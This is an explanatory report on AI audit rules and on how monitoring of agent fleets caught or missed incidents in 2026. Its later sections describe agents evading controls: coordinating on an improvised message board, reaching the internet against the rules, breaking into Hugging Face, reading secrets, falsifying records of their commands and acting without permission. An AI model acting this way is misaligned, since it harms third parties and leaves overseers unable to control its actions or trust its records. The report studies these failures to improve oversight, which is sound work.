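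The auditor's report must say whether the developer substantially complied, explain any important deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe how the auditor reached these conclusions. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. Those five years alone are ten times the EU's minimum for logs, but the Illinois rule applies to the report and doesn't require anyone to keep the traces of individual agents.

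The insurer's model supplier may well be covered, so the insurer can read the published report to learn something about how the supplier manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The insurer probably won't learn how often a customer's message can hijack a claims agent. The supplier also sets its own risk thresholds, so a clean audit would show that it followed its framework but not that the framework was strict enough.

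Developers have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. These include losing control of a model when this causes death or injury, but not ordinary payment fraud. A thousand misdirected payments of £2,000 would cost the insurer £2 million and still be far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that neither California's nor New York's law on frontier developers requires an independent audit. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it places no new legal duty on developers or on companies that run agents.

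Companies that run agents in the US are more likely to be subject to existing rules for their industry. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues note that a lender's compliance with US fair-lending law can depend on the pattern of its decisions, whichever model made them. They also cite SR 26-2, the current US supervisory guidance on model risk, which says organisations should manage the risks of interacting models as well as those of each model. They don't claim that the law or the guidance requires the monitoring system they propose, and their paper isn't legal advice. Still, a lender that can show only that each agent passed its own test may lack the evidence a supervisor asks for.

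### Management systems and tests over a period

Voluntary standards can help companies comply with laws. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A certificate for any other standard doesn't create this presumption, so a provider should check that the Journal lists a standard before paying for a certificate for this purpose.

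ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To certify the insurer, an auditor would check that it has policies, named people in charge, risk assessments, internal audits and a way to correct problems. An accountancy firm writes a SOC 2 report on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report assesses the design of those controls on one date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

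Suppose each auditor looks at the rule that a person must approve payments above £1,000 in advance. In the quarter described earlier, at least 15 of 9,200 payments broke that rule. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might be satisfied if the insurer had found these failures itself, recorded them and fixed the cause. A SOC 2 Type 2 auditor would test payments from the period and report any exceptions, but a random sample of 60 payments would miss all 15 about 91% of the time. The report could then correctly state that the sample contained no exceptions, even though the insurer's claim that every payment followed the rule was false.

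The SOC 2 Type 2 report is more useful for judging whether a particular control worked, because it describes the tests and their results. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is better evidence of whether the insurer is likely to notice and correct problems as its agents change. Neither sets a maximum attack success rate. The company being assessed also chooses much of the scope, so a supplier's SOC 2 report might cover its data centres but not the agent the insurer is buying.

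For commercial agent certificates such as AIUC-1, the insurer should similarly ask which version of the agent the assessor tested, with which tools and attacks, how many times and on what dates. It should also ask what happens to the certificate when the supplier changes the model.

NIST publishes guidance but doesn't certify agents. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues see its AI Agent Standards Initiative as part of a wider move towards monitoring during use, limits on autonomy, traceable responsibility and effective human oversight. These aims fit the records described here, but they don't define what an agent must do to pass an audit. NIST's report on monitoring, AI 800-4, found that validated methods were still scarce.

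### Matching requirements to records

| Requirement | Who has to meet it | Fleet record that helps | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Providers of high-risk systems | Traces with agent and model versions | Which fields most systems need |
| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Providers and deployers | Trace store with a deletion date for each agent | How far beyond six months to go |
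| Monitoring and suspension (Article 26) | Deployers | Violation counts, alarms, reviewers' decisions, suspension drills | What level of risk should stop an agent |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Providers | Security profiles, baselines, dependency map | Which measures to use and how often |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers, with duties for deployers under Article 26 | Traces, user complaints, time of discovery | When a gradual trend becomes an incident |
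| Annual audit (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | None from the insurer's fleet | How the model behaves in a customer's agents |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose it | Registry, risk assessments, rule changes, corrections | What rate of failure is acceptable |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Companies that choose it | Approvals, exceptions and access records for the period | Whether the scope includes the agents |

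None of these texts sets a limit on attack success or rule violations that applies to the insurer's agents. If the claims agent's attack success rate rose from 2.0% to 4.5%, the insurer could meet every requirement in the table without telling anyone, provided the agent wasn't high-risk and no other rule applied.

A single legal limit for all agents, such as 2%, would be far too loose for an agent that can empty a bank account and needlessly strict for one that books meeting rooms. It would also reward companies for testing with easy attacks. A law could instead require each company to define its measure, state the number and type of attacks, set a limit and record what it did when an agent exceeded it. An outsider could then check the limit against the results.

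The treatment of fleets is a larger gap. The AI Act applies its duties to each AI system but has no rule for deciding whether a claims agent and the estimating agent it delegates to are one system or two. If they are two, each could have complete logs and a sound monitoring plan while nobody examined the decisions they made together. Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems only "where relevant", and only for high-risk systems. It doesn't require anyone to measure the correlation between agents' failures or add up violations across agents from different suppliers.

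An insurer that is a provider can close part of this gap by including fleet-wide measures, limits and alarm rules in its Article 72 monitoring plan. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so an authority could check whether the insurer measured what it had promised to.

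## What has monitoring of real fleets caught and missed?

An insurer writing a monitoring plan has few results from working fleets to base it on. Most public results come from AI developers reporting on their own agents, which mainly write software or take tests. These developers have an interest in making their monitoring look good, although several of their reports describe its failures.

### From approving actions to watching them

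Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two datasets from late 2025 and early 2026. One comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole task. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which connects other companies' software to its models. To protect privacy, a Claude model classified the records and grouped similar ones, and the researchers couldn't read customers' data themselves. The system dropped any group with too few calls or customers, so this method can reveal general patterns but would miss one customer's dangerous agent.

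A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in late September. That figure has fallen somewhat since mid-January, and Anthropic suggests that a doubling of the user base and a return from holiday projects to office work may explain why. The earlier rise was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause.

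People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, which could explain part of the difference.

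Interruptions are weak evidence that these users would stop a harmful action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Catching harmful actions would also require staying alert for many hours. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week.

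In the API sample, 73% of tool calls seemed to involve a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, though customers may also review work in ways Anthropic can't see. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate, the insurer's fleet would take 4,000 irreversible actions a day, and probably more, because claims agents send more letters and payments than coding agents.

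Anthropic can't reliably link separate API calls into one task, so a model supplier may see a database read and an email without knowing that the same agent did both. The insurer has to keep its own traces to detect data leaks of that kind.

### The rise in action tools

The rise in action tools that Srikumar and Nguyen cite comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of 177,436 tools from public MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Stein sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and action tools, which change something. He estimated use from downloads of 3,854 servers, which together contain 42,498 of the tools. Action tools' share of estimated use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

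The study counted downloads and didn't observe whether agents called the tools. It also left out private tools, so it wouldn't include the insurer's payment tool. Software-related tools made up 90% of the downloads. The 65% figure is good evidence that developers are giving agents more power to act, but it doesn't show that 65% of agents' actions change something.

It is also compatible with Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible calls, because Stein's study counts editing a file as an action, and a user can often undo the edit. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Such a tool is hard to assess for the insurer's registry because its name gives little indication of what the agent can reach. An entry that lists "browser" should also list the accounts the browser is signed in to.

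The supply of tools is growing with less human effort. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. An organisation that reviews new tools by hand may fall behind if its developers' installations increase as fast as the supply grows.

### What OpenAI's monitor flagged

As agents work longer with fewer approvals, software does more of the supervision. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI had run for five months on coding agents its own staff used. The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules, gives each case a category and severity, and sends suspicious cases to people.

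OpenAI's monitor had read tens of millions of trajectories, or records of an agent's work. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and no real conversation triggered the highest level, reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming. Many of the moderate alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, so the count doesn't show how often agents misbehaved in ordinary work.

Some alerts led to fixes. In one case, an agent that had been denied access tried several workarounds before settling on a compliant approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent but didn't eliminate them. OpenAI reported no sign that agents had goals beyond the task, and concluded that they were sometimes too eager to finish it.

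Less than 0.1% of the internal coding traffic went unmonitored, mainly traffic from custom or local setups. 0.1% of 10 million trajectories is 10,000. Custom setups may also lack other standard controls, so the unmonitored traffic could be riskier than average.

The monitor reviews work within 30 minutes of a session ending, and people then need more time to investigate. If an agent takes a harmful action at the start of a 45-minute session, 75 minutes could pass before the monitor reviews it. That is soon enough to investigate a bad code change before release, but too late to stop a payment.

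### Why employee reports don't measure the misses

OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as others that employees might have missed. This is a useful check that the monitor catches conspicuous cases. However, employees can report only what they notice, and those cases are probably easier for the monitor to catch too.

Suppose 200 conversations contain real misbehaviour, obvious in 40 and subtle in 160. The monitor flags all 40 obvious cases and 40 of the subtle ones, while employees report 20 of the obvious ones. The monitor catches every case that employees reported but misses 120 of the 200 cases, or 60%.

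The number of reports also matters, but the article doesn't give it. Even if the reports were a random sample of all misbehaviour, 20 matches out of 20 would be consistent with a monitor that misses 14% of cases.

If a monitor raises no top-level alerts across 10 million independent trajectories, the true rate of such alerts is probably below 3 in 10 million. But if the monitor catches only a tenth of serious cases, the upper limit on the rate of those cases is ten times higher, or 3 in a million. A monitor that uses the same model as the agents it reads might also share their weaknesses.

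OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure what share of violations its monitor misses in real work. In a separate test, an agent tried to sabotage code changes and the monitor detected every attempt, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real use in several ways. Planted violations would give a better estimate, particularly if the people who write them don't know what the monitor already detects.

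### Incidents in 2026

The monitor's coverage figure applied only to internal coding. In its technical report on a July attack, OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on coding rather than on research work, which includes training and testing. OpenAI's agents launched the attack from the testing environment, breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of whether they could find and exploit software flaws.

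Anthropic and Meta also had incidents that year:

| | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's three breaches | Meta data exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents were doing | Under test at OpenAI | Under test with an outside partner | Internal use |
| Date of event | 11–13 July | April to July | By 18 March |
| Discovery | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Probably within hours |
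| Developer's detection delay | 9 days | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Probably about two hours |
| Public disclosure | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Anthropic, 30 July | Press report, which Meta confirmed |

OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the attack in a joint announcement with Hugging Face. The dates of Anthropic's breaches come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident database. The delay for Meta is inferred from how long the exposure lasted.

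In the earlier Claude faults, customers complained before Anthropic's own checks found the cause. These agents were being tested and had no customers to complain, so their developers had to rely on their own records or on the victims. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the attacks on theirs.

These cases also can't show how often incidents happen. The Decoder reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, and no count includes the incidents that nobody found.

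### Warnings without an owner

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board on 5–6 July |
| 27 June | An alarm led responders to a cyber test whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
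| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline, withdrew credentials and fixed the flaw; restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a security incident | Asked whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alarm showed unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | Began stopping the tests |
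| 20 July | The agents' files contained Hugging Face credentials | Contacted Hugging Face and established the link |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says only that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The alarms on 27 June and 5 July both worked, and people investigated them. Some responders knew about the message board in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not. They repaired the shared service and let the tests resume, but the repair closed only one route to the internet. Agents kept looking for others and had access again on 8 July.

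OpenAI says such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents. A security team may see a server flaw where a research team sees a model cheating on a test, and the test will continue if neither team has the authority to stop it for the other's reason. The insurer could have the same problem if its fraud team sees a strange payment and its AI team sees a strange trace, so it should name one person who can suspend the agent on either kind of evidence.

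The alarm on 19 July came from activity inside OpenAI's systems that played no part in the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role in the attack. Neither company had established who the attacker was from its own records alone. OpenAI's responders confirmed the link by comparing records with Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials they found and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

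The report also gives a rare measurement of how long it takes to stop agents. The alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created an administrator account, which responders deleted just over eight hours after it was created. At the insurer, 100 claims agents would take about 23,000 actions in five and a half hours.

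### Records nobody read

Anthropic found its three breaches in records it already had. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and identified all three breaches the next day. The earliest had happened in April.

The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read a random 1% of the runs, it would have had a 94% chance of missing all six. A full search worked because Anthropic was looking for something specific, an agent reaching the internet when it shouldn't have, so software could narrow the search before anyone read a transcript closely.

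The signal was even clearer in the transcripts of the four runs that affected one organisation. In each, the model wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, and then continued. A monitor reading the reasoning during the test might have alerted someone at that point. In a different breach, a newer test model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

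In the remaining breach, an agent published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. The public package registry's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour. Anthropic learned of the incident only during its July review, so the removal evidently didn't alert anyone who could connect it with the test. An organisation can watch for outside signals like this removal by giving agents their own email addresses and accounts, and sending any warnings about those accounts to the team that runs the agents.

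Responsibility was unclear here too. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have checked the connection beforehand, watched the logs live or reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. The insurer would face a similar risk if it and a supplier each assumed that the other was monitoring the estimating agent.

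Reading every trace closely takes a lot of time, so it helps to know where trouble is likely. In OpenAI's test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a task outside it. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the board. The insurer could give priority to traces in which an agent has failed repeatedly or run far longer than usual, since an agent that can't finish a claim by permitted means may try means that aren't permitted.

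### Missing and altered records

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Failures like this are visible only across the whole fleet, so a system that scored each agent separately could have missed the coordination.

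The researchers worked from those messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that AI agents, which the researchers describe as often unreliable, did much of the reading. The researchers also lacked records of a small share of the relevant activity. For both reasons, their exact counts are less reliable than their general account. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI, partly for experiments.

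Some of the records were also inaccurate. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found that the agent had made it look as if it had run a different command, though the changes were small. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different records, but an auditor would still have to establish which record was reliable. Recording at the tool gateway would reduce the risk of relying on an altered record.

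Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the service that the agents turned into a message board, so the credential alone couldn't show which agent had done what. OpenAI has since removed the shared credential from new workloads.

Its inventory of running models was also incomplete. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work using the family of models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July they found another version still running with little traffic. A registry linking every running copy to its original model would make such a shutdown easier to verify, as would a search for activity afterwards.

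In an incident at Meta, a log of the agent's actions would have missed the step that exposed data, because an employee took it. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed the advice, which exposed large amounts of data to engineers who had no right to see it. The exposure lasted over two hours, and Meta gave it its second-highest internal severity rating. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) describes the exposed material as sensitive company and user data.

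The agent's trace might have ended with a forum post, while the change that exposed the data appeared under an employee's name. To connect the post to the change, an investigator needs the post, the record of who changed the access and some note that the change followed the agent's advice. An approval step before the post would have helped, as would an ordinary check on the employee's change, whoever suggested it.

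### What the companies changed

OpenAI extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

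This rule reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. It could also cut the time between a severe alert and a pause to about an hour, from more than five and a half hours on 19 July. Since most flags are false when violations are rare, the rule will work only if it applies to a small class of severe alerts. Otherwise staff will halt too much work, or start dismissing alerts quickly to avoid doing so.

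OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this attack, and it doesn't report a false-alarm rate. Replaying attacks its designers haven't seen would be a better test of the system. An earlier page would have helped only if someone had then stopped the agents.

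OpenAI plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause work or allow it to restart. These changes address the confusion of June and July more directly than another alarm would. OpenAI is also limiting its research systems' access to outside networks, so that safety depends less on how quickly staff react.

Anthropic said it would expand continuous monitoring of test transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them and check its suppliers more rigorously. OECD reports that Anthropic also temporarily halted AI training, strengthened security and made organisational changes. Continuous review should shorten a delay of several months, but the companies still need to agree who checks the network before a test begins, because monitoring can only detect a connection that is already open.

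According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents like these systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. On METR's own visit to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from the free model access and could publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI could remove non-public information. Their assignment covered the agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July. It excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, so their report can't confirm why staff let the tests continue or whether the new alerts would have stopped them.
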